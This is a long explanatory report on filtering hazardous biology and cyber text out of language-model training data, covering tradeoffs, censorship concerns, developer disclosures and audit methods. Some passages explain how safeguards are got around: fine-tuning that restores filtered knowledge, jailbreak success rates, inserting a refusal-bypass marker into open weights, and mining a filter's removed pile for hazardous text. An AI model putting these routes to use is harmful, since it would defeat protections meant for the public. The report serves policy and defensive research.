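Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would classify the data they plan to collect, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Other countries would need similar rules, since data published abroad would be available everywhere.

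### The cost to vaccine and surveillance work

Researchers in this area accept that these safeguards could hinder protective work. Black and colleagues warn that weaker virus models may slow the design of antigens, the parts of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise, when speed matters most. Predictions of immune escape can also help vaccine designers identify the mutations their product must withstand and help surveillance laboratories decide which new variants deserve attention.

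Virologists can get around a filter on an open-weight model by fine-tuning the model on viral proteins, as easily as an attacker can. Such fine-tuning is already a research method, as in *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes* (Sawhney et al., 2025). The filter is a greater inconvenience for a small public-health laboratory with nobody who can train models.

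Data controls could hinder legitimate users more, because fine-tuning can't replace data they aren't allowed to see. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researchers behind the proposal respond that most biological data should stay open and only a narrow band needs protection. But the first restricted level covers new sequences from any virus that infects animals or plants, which surveillance laboratories routinely produce. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. The proposal's guaranteed deadlines and right of appeal are meant to prevent such delays and arbitrary decisions.

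They would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that laboratories could share data in real time. This exemption would not help a laboratory trying to work out whether a virus circulating in bats or poultry is about to cause an outbreak, because data on that virus would still be restricted.

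## Weighing lost protective knowledge and other objections

Filtering could have drawbacks beyond making models somewhat less helpful to vaccine designers and surveillance laboratories. Critics argue that a model has to know about a danger to handle it safely, that censors can use the same tools, and that a filter could make developers overconfident. Some of these objections apply to every filter, while others apply mainly to filters that remove most of a field.

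### Whether a model must know a danger to avoid it

The evidence for this objection comes from studies of filtering toxic text, such as insults and hate speech. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that models trained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxic text. Later studies examined whether such models are also harder to control.

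Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text. (This is a different group from the one that made the WMDP benchmark.) They added posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, in amounts from 0% to 25%. They then used activation steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity away from it as the model writes. These are the toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on one set of prompts, with the loss on ordinary text in brackets:

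| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.4 (2.60) | 36.3 (2.63) | 19.8 (2.88) |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 (2.62) | 16.3 (2.65) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the strongly steered clean model and lost much less general performance. Preference training, a more common way of adjusting a finished model, also worked better on the model trained on 4chan posts. The benefit under steering began to shrink when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

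Li and colleagues explain this with a measure they call entanglement:

entanglement of a concept = largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's direction

A value near 1 means that two concepts lie along almost the same line, so steering a model along one also changes the other. In a toy model, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore have no distinct "toxicity" direction to steer against.

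The evidence about deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering applied to both models, an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the model trained on 10% toxic text. Chance could explain that difference. Strong steering also damaged the second model's general performance more, which may have made it worse at complying with any request.

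Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a similar effect in 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained one model on all of it and another only on text that scored 0. Both models then learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After some further fine-tuning on school mathematics, harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time against the first model and 43.8% against the second. The researchers then added other kinds of text to the safest subset, one after another:

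| Training text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why the requests are wrong | 20.0% |

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% may be only partly due to missing knowledge of harm, because keeping only the safest text also narrows the range of subjects in the training data. But the later rows suggest that training on text that covers harmful subjects in a suitable context benefits a model.

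O'Brien and colleagues reply that these findings apply to dispositions, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, which do not require precise knowledge. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training data, so removing that part can leave a model unable to supply them even when it complies with a request. The researchers present this explanation as speculation, but it fits their fine-tuning results, in which filtering protected against the recovery of biology knowledge but not of harmful compliance.

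In the attack figures, Maini and colleagues measured how often a model complied with requests, not how useful its answers were. A model without weapons knowledge might comply more often and still be less useful to an attacker. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on filtering to make a model polite or law-abiding, but a much weaker reason to keep rare technical details about weapons in the training data.

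Detecting dangerous requests is a separate task, and a developer that hosts its own model can train a classifier on the removed text to do it.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Developers would still want a filtered model to refuse questions about weapons, since a muddled answer could mislead someone or contain a useful fragment. Rathi and Radford tested whether a filtered model can be trained to refuse, using medicine as the removed subject. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to give one-sentence refusals to common health questions and to answer other requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the experiment with three random seeds.

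The model trained with placeholders instead of medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other requests notably more often. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused harmless requests almost as often as health questions.

A token-filtered model needs only to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text to refuse correctly in this test. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way, because an insult can consist entirely of words that also appear in harmless text. The document filter may have done poorly because many of the documents it kept still contained medical words. The model may have found those words familiar without learning enough medicine to recognise the subject.

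That distinction is too crude for many purposes. Token-filtered models are poor at telling subfields of medicine apart, so Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine control over several removed subjects. A developer that removed everything about nerve agents, for example, might struggle to make the model refuse questions about producing them but answer questions about treating victims.

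This is mainly a problem for broad filters, but a narrow filter could have the opposite problem. It would leave most of virology in the corpus, so most words in a dangerous virology question would be familiar to the model. The refusal test used a filter that removed a whole field, so it doesn't show whether token filtering would keep its advantage with a narrow filter.

### What doctors and researchers would lose

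Researchers have hardly measured how much legitimate users lose when data is filtered. Roland and colleagues argue that a developer that withholds a dual-use capability also withholds its benefits, because the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines is also relevant to biological weapons. None of the text-filtering experiments described so far asked doctors, vaccine designers or biosecurity researchers to work with a filtered model.

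How much protective knowledge people would lose depends on their work. A doctor treating a rare infection mostly needs information about symptoms, tests and treatments, which a careful filter would keep. A biosecurity researcher who decides which DNA orders a company should block, or whether a new mutation is alarming, may need the findings that the filter targets. Better classifiers would help the doctor but not the researcher, and many cyber defenders also need the kind of information a filter is meant to remove.

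A developer needs a way to give such users controlled access to the knowledge. The most direct way is to train a filtered model for the public and other models for vetted users, but every combination of permitted subjects then needs its own training run. Training one filtered model and fine-tuning a copy for each subject costs less, although each copy takes up computing hardware even when few people use it.

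### Modules that a developer can switch off

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM to produce all the versions in one training run. It needs a label for each piece of training text, either "general" or one of the domains to be controlled (four in their main experiment). The method works as follows:

1. In each layer of the model, the researchers add four small modules, one per domain, beside the large block that processes each token (the core).
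2. When the model trains on general text, the core is active and learns from it. On a random 20% of these batches, one module is also active, so that the model gets used to working with or without modules.
3. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module are both active. The module always learns from the text, but the core and the other shared parts learn from it only half the time.
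4. After training, the developer chooses which modules to leave on for each user.

The output of a layer's block is then:

output = core(input) + sum over modules of switch × module(input)

Each module's switch is 1 or 0, so a module that is off contributes nothing. Training the shared parts on some of a domain's text makes the model better at that domain when its module is on, but the model also retains more knowledge of the domain when the module is off. The developer can adjust this tradeoff by changing how often the shared parts learn from such text.

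The team compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained only on general text and four that each added one domain. The filtered models took five training runs, while GRAM took one. GRAM's four switches allow 16 combinations, so a developer that wanted all of them would need even more filtered models.

In the experiment with children's stories, GRAM's average compute ratio was 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep and 0.94 on general stories, compared with 0.96 on both for filtering. GRAM also worked with 20 separate topics, though the models then retained slightly more of the switched-off topics. As with filtering, the gap on removed domains grew with model size.

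An open-weight release with the sensitive modules deleted would give the public roughly what a filtered model offers. The developer would also have to guard the deleted modules. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. If one leaked, people who had downloaded the rest of the model could presumably add it back without fine-tuning.

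### Marking hazardous sentences instead of deleting them

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the answers it should refuse to give. Their method, Token Inoculation, further trains a finished model on the WMDP biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker comes just before the answer, and to refuse the same questions when there is no marker. The provider never inserts the marker for ordinary users.

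On a 14-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because a refusal counts as a failure to answer. Average accuracy on harmless exam questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Refusal training without the hazardous answers lowered the WMDP score further, to 1.9%, but reduced the harmless average to 47.9%.

Without multiple-choice options, the marked model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. It also refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, so virologists would still find it frustrating. A model given plain refusal training refused 48.2% of the ordinary questions. Wrong answers can still be unsafe. Language-model judges found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of the answers from a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, even though it answered only 8.4% of the questions correctly. The figure was 6.9% for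 Token Inoculation and 45.0% for the original model.

In another experiment relevant to the dispute about dispositions and facts, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the marked examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions (a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs). Knowing precise facts may therefore help a model refuse selectively, even if lacking them makes it less dangerous. The experiment doesn't settle how a filtered model would behave, because all the models started with the knowledge, and training on wrong answers could have harmed their judgement in other ways.

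Users who type the marker into a question gain nothing, and the model even refuses slightly more often. But someone who has the weights can put the marker directly before the answer, where the model learned to respond to it. Lee and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the weights private and do not claim to protect against such a person. The three approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | How vetted users get access | Main drawback | On open weights |
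|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | They use a fuller model | Extra training or hosting for each version | The developer can publish only the filtered version |
| GRAM | The developer switches on modules | The shared parts learn some hazardous material | The developer must delete the sensitive modules first |
| Token Inoculation | The provider could insert the marker | The model still refuses many harmless questions | Anyone can insert the marker |

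For open-weight models, then, none of these methods gives vetted users more than everyone else unless the developer keeps something back.

### Censorship and private control

A hazard filter would remove political dissent just as well if its owner changed the list of forbidden subjects. *Position* describes AI safety methods as tools that suit any purpose, and argues that some governments already use them for censorship. It cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official newspaper has also been building a training corpus of text that party leaders consider safe.

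Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. According to *Position*, Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that language.

Filtering is hard for most people to misuse because it requires control of the training process, a lot of computing power and considerable expertise. But it changes a model more deeply than the alternatives do. *Position* reports an argument that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance" because they let people in repressive countries get around restrictions. A jailbreak cannot recover a fact that the model never learned, which makes filtering useful for censorship as well as for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model.

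Censors would have trouble hiding a famous massacre from a model, however. Filters work best on facts that appear in a few documents, and a famous massacre appears in many thousands, in many languages and often in passing. A company that filtered the open web would probably miss enough of these documents for the model to learn what happened. A state that also controls what people publish could keep much more from the model. Local abuses that only a few witnesses have described would be easier to erase.

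Private companies could misuse filtering too. *Position* counts filtering as misuse when a few powerful actors use it to serve their own interests at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. A handful of companies in the United States and China produce most of the leading models. A company that wants to sell in a strict country might apply that country's rules everywhere to avoid maintaining several versions of its model. Filtering makes such decisions harder to notice. Users who get a refusal can at least tell that someone has restricted the topic, whereas a filtered model may give them a vague or wrong answer.

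One reply to this objection is that governments that want to censor AI can ban foreign models outright, and many democracies have laws and courts that limit such abuse. Another is that Chinese companies were filtering by keyword before the detailed studies of hazard filtering appeared, so keeping that research secret would not have stopped them. *Position* recommends outside audits, tests that detect suppressed information, and competition among many developers, not an end to safety research. Competition would help against a company that filters too much, but it would also weaken hazard filtering, because an attacker could choose the model with the weakest filter.

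The objection applies to narrow filters as well as broad ones, since both give someone the authority to choose what to filter out. A narrow filter does reduce the danger, because outsiders can check a short list of weapons-related subjects more easily than a large classifier with a vague definition of harm.

### False assurance and diverted effort

A filter can also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. This objection rests more on reasoning than on measurements, but O'Brien and colleagues give it some support by warning that their filters removed enough text to change the models in ways that standard tests might not detect.

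In the worst case, a developer that planned to keep a model's weights private publishes them because the filtered model scores at chance on a hazard test. If an attacker can restore the missing knowledge with the right papers and a little compute, the public may be at greater risk than if the developer had never built the filter. The filter would have worked as measured, but the developer would have been wrong to treat a low score as a reason to drop another safeguard.

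O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could cite a model's resistance to many different attacks as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The strength of that argument depends on how good the attacks are and, for open-weight models, also on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control.

Filtering could also take effort away from better safeguards. Running the detectors takes little compute, but expert labels and comparison models are expensive, and the same specialists could instead improve classifiers or test models for jailbreaks. This objection is stronger for closed models, which can use those other safeguards, than for open-weight ones.

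### Whether a narrow filter would avoid the problem

Narrow filters would greatly reduce the harm to doctors, students and most biologists, but the evidence for filtering comes mainly from broad filters. Wei's account of Anthropic's experience suggests that removing only very specific information has little effect on a capable model. If that holds generally, a developer could not answer the objections to broad filtering by promising a narrow filter, because it might not work.

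A developer that keeps its model weights private can avoid much of this dilemma by giving vetted users a less filtered model or modules that supply the removed knowledge. A developer that releases open weights must either publish the knowledge to everyone or withhold it from everyone. Withholding it would most hurt people who have a legitimate need but cannot restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, such as a doctor in a poor country who relies on a free model.

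## Disclosing and verifying a filter without spreading what it found

A developer that filters its training data has to decide how much to tell outsiders about the filter. Regulators, researchers and people who build on the model need enough detail to judge it. But the flagged documents, the detector and the list of terms could help someone looking for hazardous text.

### What developers have disclosed

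In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI said it used its moderation tool and safety classifiers to filter pretraining data, and it named CBRN text as a target. It reused those filters for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In the gpt-oss model card, as quoted by Fortune, OpenAI said it filtered for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In its system card for GPT-5, from the same month, OpenAI described filtering out personal information and harmful content but did not mention CBRN. It may well have kept the CBRN filter, but readers can't tell from the card.

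Anthropic has published more about how a filter works than about whether it uses one. Chen and colleagues described their detectors, their threshold and the effect on test scores, but not the share of data they removed. They did not say that any released Claude model had been filtered this way. They read some of the flagged documents and found that these matched what they wanted to remove, but did not report how many they read.

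In a post about chemical and biological weapons, Jerry Wei wrote in brackets that Anthropic had also tried filtering data related to models using tools to do their own research, but that this "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". People sometimes cite this remark as Anthropic's finding about filtering in general. Wei doubted ordinary filtering for different reasons, namely that narrow filters had little effect and broad ones had drawbacks.

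A commenter in a forum discussion of Wei's post went further, writing that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN text from Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, and that the result was inconclusive. Anthropic did apply those safeguards to Opus 4 because, in words quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make CBRN weapons. This is consistent with the commenter's account but doesn't confirm it.

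Maiwald and colleagues write that developers of production models widely use filtering to remove dual-use information, citing the technical reports for Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, among others. Those two reports only weakly support the claim. Meta described removing websites with unsafe or adult content or a lot of personal information, and Google described filters against unsafe output and personal data. Neither company named weapons as a target. Google tested Gemma 3 on CBRN questions and reported that the model had little knowledge in this area, but did not attribute this to a filter.

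The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has gone furthest in reporting a filter's effect on a released model. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments, where a model practises tasks for rewards. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

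The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five and did better than its predecessor, K3. The comparison cannot separate the effect of removing text from the effect of removing practice tasks.

K3.1 Pro is not a clear case of pretraining filtering either. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot made the removals during midtraining and reinforcement learning, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. K3.1 Pro's weights therefore probably still contain whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. Outsiders can't check what that was because Moonshot has not disclosed K3's pretraining datasets, according to NVIDIA's model card, *Kimi K3*.

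The table covers these developers and some others. "Not disclosed" means only that the developer's main technical documents for that model do not appear to contain the information.

| Developer and model | Domain named | Method | Amount removed | Evaluation of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) | CBRN, among other harmful content | Moderation tool and safety classifiers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
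| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Mainly biosecurity | GPT-4o's CBRN filters | Not disclosed | Fine-tuning attacks on the finished model, no unfiltered twin |
| Anthropic, research models (2025) | CBRN | Small classifier | Not disclosed | Twin models: a third less above-chance accuracy on WMDP |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Not disclosed | General terms only | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google, Gemma 3 (2025) | Unsafe content and personal data, not weapons | General terms only | Not disclosed | CBRN questions, no unfiltered twin |
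| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | "Safety", undefined | General terms only | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Unsafe and adult sites, personal data | Filters on websites | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (2025) | "Safety", undefined | Automatic labels on the corpus | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek, V3 (2024) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
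| Mistral | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Cyber | Removal of data and tasks, no details | Not disclosed | Internal test: 81.0% against 90.5% |
| Beam (2026) | Personal data and sexual content, not weapons | Automated removal and redaction | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

In 2025, EleutherAI complained that no company described its method, the amount it removed and the measured effect. That is therefore still largely true. Moonshot has reported an effect but has not described its method in any detail. Anthropic has described a method without saying that any product uses it. None of the companies in the table has said how much data it removed.

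### How the work itself can spread hazardous text

A filter sorts a huge corpus into a large pile of mostly harmless text and a small pile with a much higher concentration of hazardous text. The increase in concentration is easy to calculate:

concentration factor = precision ÷ share of the corpus that is hazardous

In the earlier example of a billion documents, 1 in 10,000 was hazardous. The one-stage filter had a precision of 0.94%, so hazardous documents were 94 times as concentrated in the pile it removed as in the corpus. When two detectors both had to flag a document, precision was 15%, about 1,500 times the concentration in the corpus. Someone reading that second pile at random would find a hazardous document about once in every six or seven. A more precise filter therefore leaves a more dangerous pile. Anyone who also has the filter's scores can find hazardous documents faster by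 reading the highest-scoring ones first.

Someone who doesn't have the removed documents can use the classifier to find similar ones. The web pages in most corpora are public, so they could run the classifier over a similar collection and keep what it flags. They could also use the scores as feedback on their own notes, though a high score means only that the text resembles the classifier's training examples, not that it is correct.

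Governments publish the names of listed pathogens and scheduled chemicals, so an attacker learns nothing new from a blocklist made only of those names. A list that experts drew up from private knowledge reveals more, because including an obscure component or technique confirms that it matters. Physicists with security clearances face the same problem when they label nuclear text.

How serious these hazards are depends on what the filter targets. The documents O'Brien and colleagues removed seem a fairly poor resource for an attacker, because they included a lot of ordinary medicine and restored less of the lost knowledge than the WMDP papers did. A precise filter designed by weapons specialists would produce a much smaller and more useful collection.

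### What research groups chose to withhold

The WMDP team published its benchmark questions but put the biology papers behind a registration form, and O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have to apply for access. Registration discourages casual downloading and records who has the collection. It offers little further protection because the papers came from a public biomedical database, though anyone without access would have to select them again.

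O'Brien and colleagues released their models, filtering code and training mixes, so other researchers can repeat the experiments or use the models to study unlearning. They did not release the removed documents as a separate collection. Withholding them gives limited protection when a project is otherwise this open, because anyone can compare a published filtered corpus with a public original and find what is missing. Developers who publish all their training data therefore have the hardest choice, since doing so also discloses what the filter removed. The research value probably justifies that disclosure for a filter based on a proxy benchmark, but probably not for one that targeted actual weapons designs.

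Maiwald and colleagues were the most cautious. They considered their main finding, that an attacker can reverse filtering in protein models with few resources, a possible information hazard itself. They published it because it shows the need for other safeguards, but did not release the weights of their pretrained and fine-tuned models, the filtered and withheld data, or the fine-tuning code.

Withholding the files gives modest protection. All the sequences came from public sources, and the paper gives the rules for each filter and the training settings, which it describes as everything needed to reproduce the results. Someone who wants a protein model that has learned viral sequences can also download the original ESM-2. Even a careless or unskilled person could therefore avoid most of the work that withholding the files creates, while other researchers have to repeat the pretraining before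 they can check how hard it is to recover the filtered capability. Withholding would make more sense for a stronger model with no public equivalent.

These considerations don't explain why companies withhold totals, because an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a developer removed 2% of its midtraining documents or that the filter caught 93% of planted ones. Commercial secrecy and copyright, the reasons EleutherAI's Stella Biderman gave to Fortune, are more likely explanations. A developer could safely publish the domains it filtered, the type of detector, the share removed at each stage, the estimated recall with its uncertainty, and a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. It needs to protect only the detector's weights, the expert labels and the flagged documents.

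### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and they do not have to disclose trade secrets. Most hazardous science is legal to publish, so a developer can complete this part of the template without mentioning a CBRN filter.

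The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, including how they cleaned and filtered the data. They give this to the EU's AI Office on request, not to the public. Open-source developers must publish the summary, but they are exempt from the documentation requirement unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the EU AI Act. It lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure, along with others such as monitoring inputs and outputs, and signatories can choose which measures to use. They agree to report their risk assessments and safeguards to the AI Office. If a developer relies on a filter, the AI Office should get a fuller account of it than the public does, because the code lets developers leave sensitive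 details out of the published version.

Two California laws took effect in January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified it and why. On a plain reading, this covers hazard filtering, though a phrase such as "to improve safety and quality" might be enough to comply. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which they may redact to protect trade secrets and public safety. It doesn't require a filter, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages these risks, so a company that falsely claimed to use a filter, or greatly exaggerated one, could face a penalty.

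Chinese export rules may also affect filtering. The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 China's government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. The proposal was still open for comment. If the final rules covered published weights, Chinese developers would have a legal reason to weaken their models' cyber skills, though not necessarily to disclose how they did it.

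None of these laws requires developers to publish a filter's recall or the share of text it removed, so outsiders who want to verify a developer's claim about its filter must test it themselves.

### Testing what the model knows

The easiest way to check a filter is to test the model on specialised questions from the target domain, in a format that gives no clues to the answers. If the model does well, the filter failed or never existed, but a low score is much harder to interpret.

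British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's cyber skills in 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that on 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20. Moonshot had not disclosed filtering K3's pretraining data, but a reader who believed it had done so could take this result as confirmation.

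The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another explanation. An American official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, K3 could have picked up Fable's general skills but little of its hacking ability, because the public version of Fable passes risky cyber requests to a weaker model. The test was also limited, because the institutes could run only some of their evaluations given how K3 was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its ability on a single benchmark.

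A hosted model can also appear to lack knowledge because the provider blocks the question. The independent *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 in two configurations. One used Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. The other used the published weights on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no such filter. Testing the weights directly avoids the provider's filter, but because the reasoning setting also changed, either change could explain a difference in results. An auditor checking for missing knowledge should change one setting at a time and use the one that gives the highest score.

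### Testing how fast the knowledge comes back

Fine-tuning can show whether a developer filtered hazardous knowledge out or only suppressed it. An auditor could start with harmless text, such as the encyclopedia articles that undid circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. If a supposedly filtered model regained its knowledge of virology after training on such articles, that knowledge must already have been in its weights. The auditor could then fine-tune the model on a few specialised papers and test it on facts that those papers don't contain. A large gain would also point to suppressed knowledge.

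*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes filtering as uniquely durable because a user can't reactivate a capability the model never learned. That is true, but the user can still teach the model that capability, and these tests help distinguish teaching from reactivation. A slow recovery is evidence that the knowledge was missing, but it doesn't show that a filter was the reason, since the corpus may have contained little relevant text before filtering.

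Published weights don't guarantee that anyone can run such tests. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Few universities could adjust all the weights, which usually takes several times as much memory as running the model. A developer could help by training two small models, one on the filtered corpus and one on the original, and giving both to outside testers. They would show whether the filter works at that size, but not how the large model behaves.

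ITHome also reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's internal cyber test, above K3.1 Pro's 81.0%. DeepSeek usually publishes its weights, so even if an audit fully confirmed Moonshot's claim, attackers might use a different model.

### Inspecting the data

An auditor with access to the corpus can check the filter by reading random samples of the documents it kept and the documents it removed. The kept documents let the auditor put an upper limit on how much hazardous text remains, although recall is hard to estimate when hazards are rare. The removed documents show how much harmless text the filter discarded. The auditor has to choose the samples, because a developer could pick ones that make the filter look better than it is.

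Such an audit exposes more people to the hazardous text, so only a few people should read it, in a secure setting, and they should report only totals. The auditor could also bring a private set of hazardous documents and have the filter score them on an isolated computer. The developer would not see the documents, and the auditor would not leave with a copy of the classifier.

Even a perfect audit of the data would not prove that the developer trained the model on the corpus the auditor saw. It also would not prove that the model lacks the capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

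### Linking a model to its data

A developer can use hashes to prove that it has not changed a corpus since a given date. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. The developer computes a hash for each document, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one hash is left. It publishes that final hash before training starts. An auditor can later ask for any document by its number, and the developer hands it over with the other hashes needed to recompute the published one. In a corpus of a billion documents, each check takes about 30 hashes.

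To show that the model was trained on that corpus, the developer also needs to save copies of the model at regular intervals and record the order of the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a scheme of this kind in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The auditor picks a stretch of training between two saved copies, repeats it with the recorded data, and checks that the result matches, apart from small differences due to hardware. If the developer falsified a share s of the stretches and the auditor repeats k of them at random, then:

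chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 5% of the stretches are false, repeating 59 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false stretch. In a run with 1,000 stretches, that would take about 6% of the original compute. But if a developer hid a small hazardous dataset in a single stretch, the same audit would have only a 6% chance of finding it. The method is therefore better at confirming that a developer used broadly the corpus it described than at ruling out a small secret addition.

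The records can leak information. If a developer published the hash of every document it kept, anyone with the original web crawl could compute the same hashes and see which documents were missing. The developer should publish only the final code, and mix a secret random number into each document's hash so that nobody can test guesses against the hashes it later reveals.

The records also have to cover every stage of training. For K3.1 Pro, they would need to start with the pretraining of K3, because even a complete account of the later stages would leave out most of the text the model learned from.
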